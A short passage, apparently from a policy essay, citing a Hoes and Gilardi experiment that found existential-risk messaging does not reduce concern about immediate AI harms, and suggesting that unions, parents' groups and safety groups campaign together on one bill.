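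Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about catastrophe and warning about immediate harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Unions and parents' groups could therefore keep campaigning on the harms their members see, while safety groups press for audits and limits on dangerous models in the same bill. Each group would then have to refuse any separate deal the industry offered.
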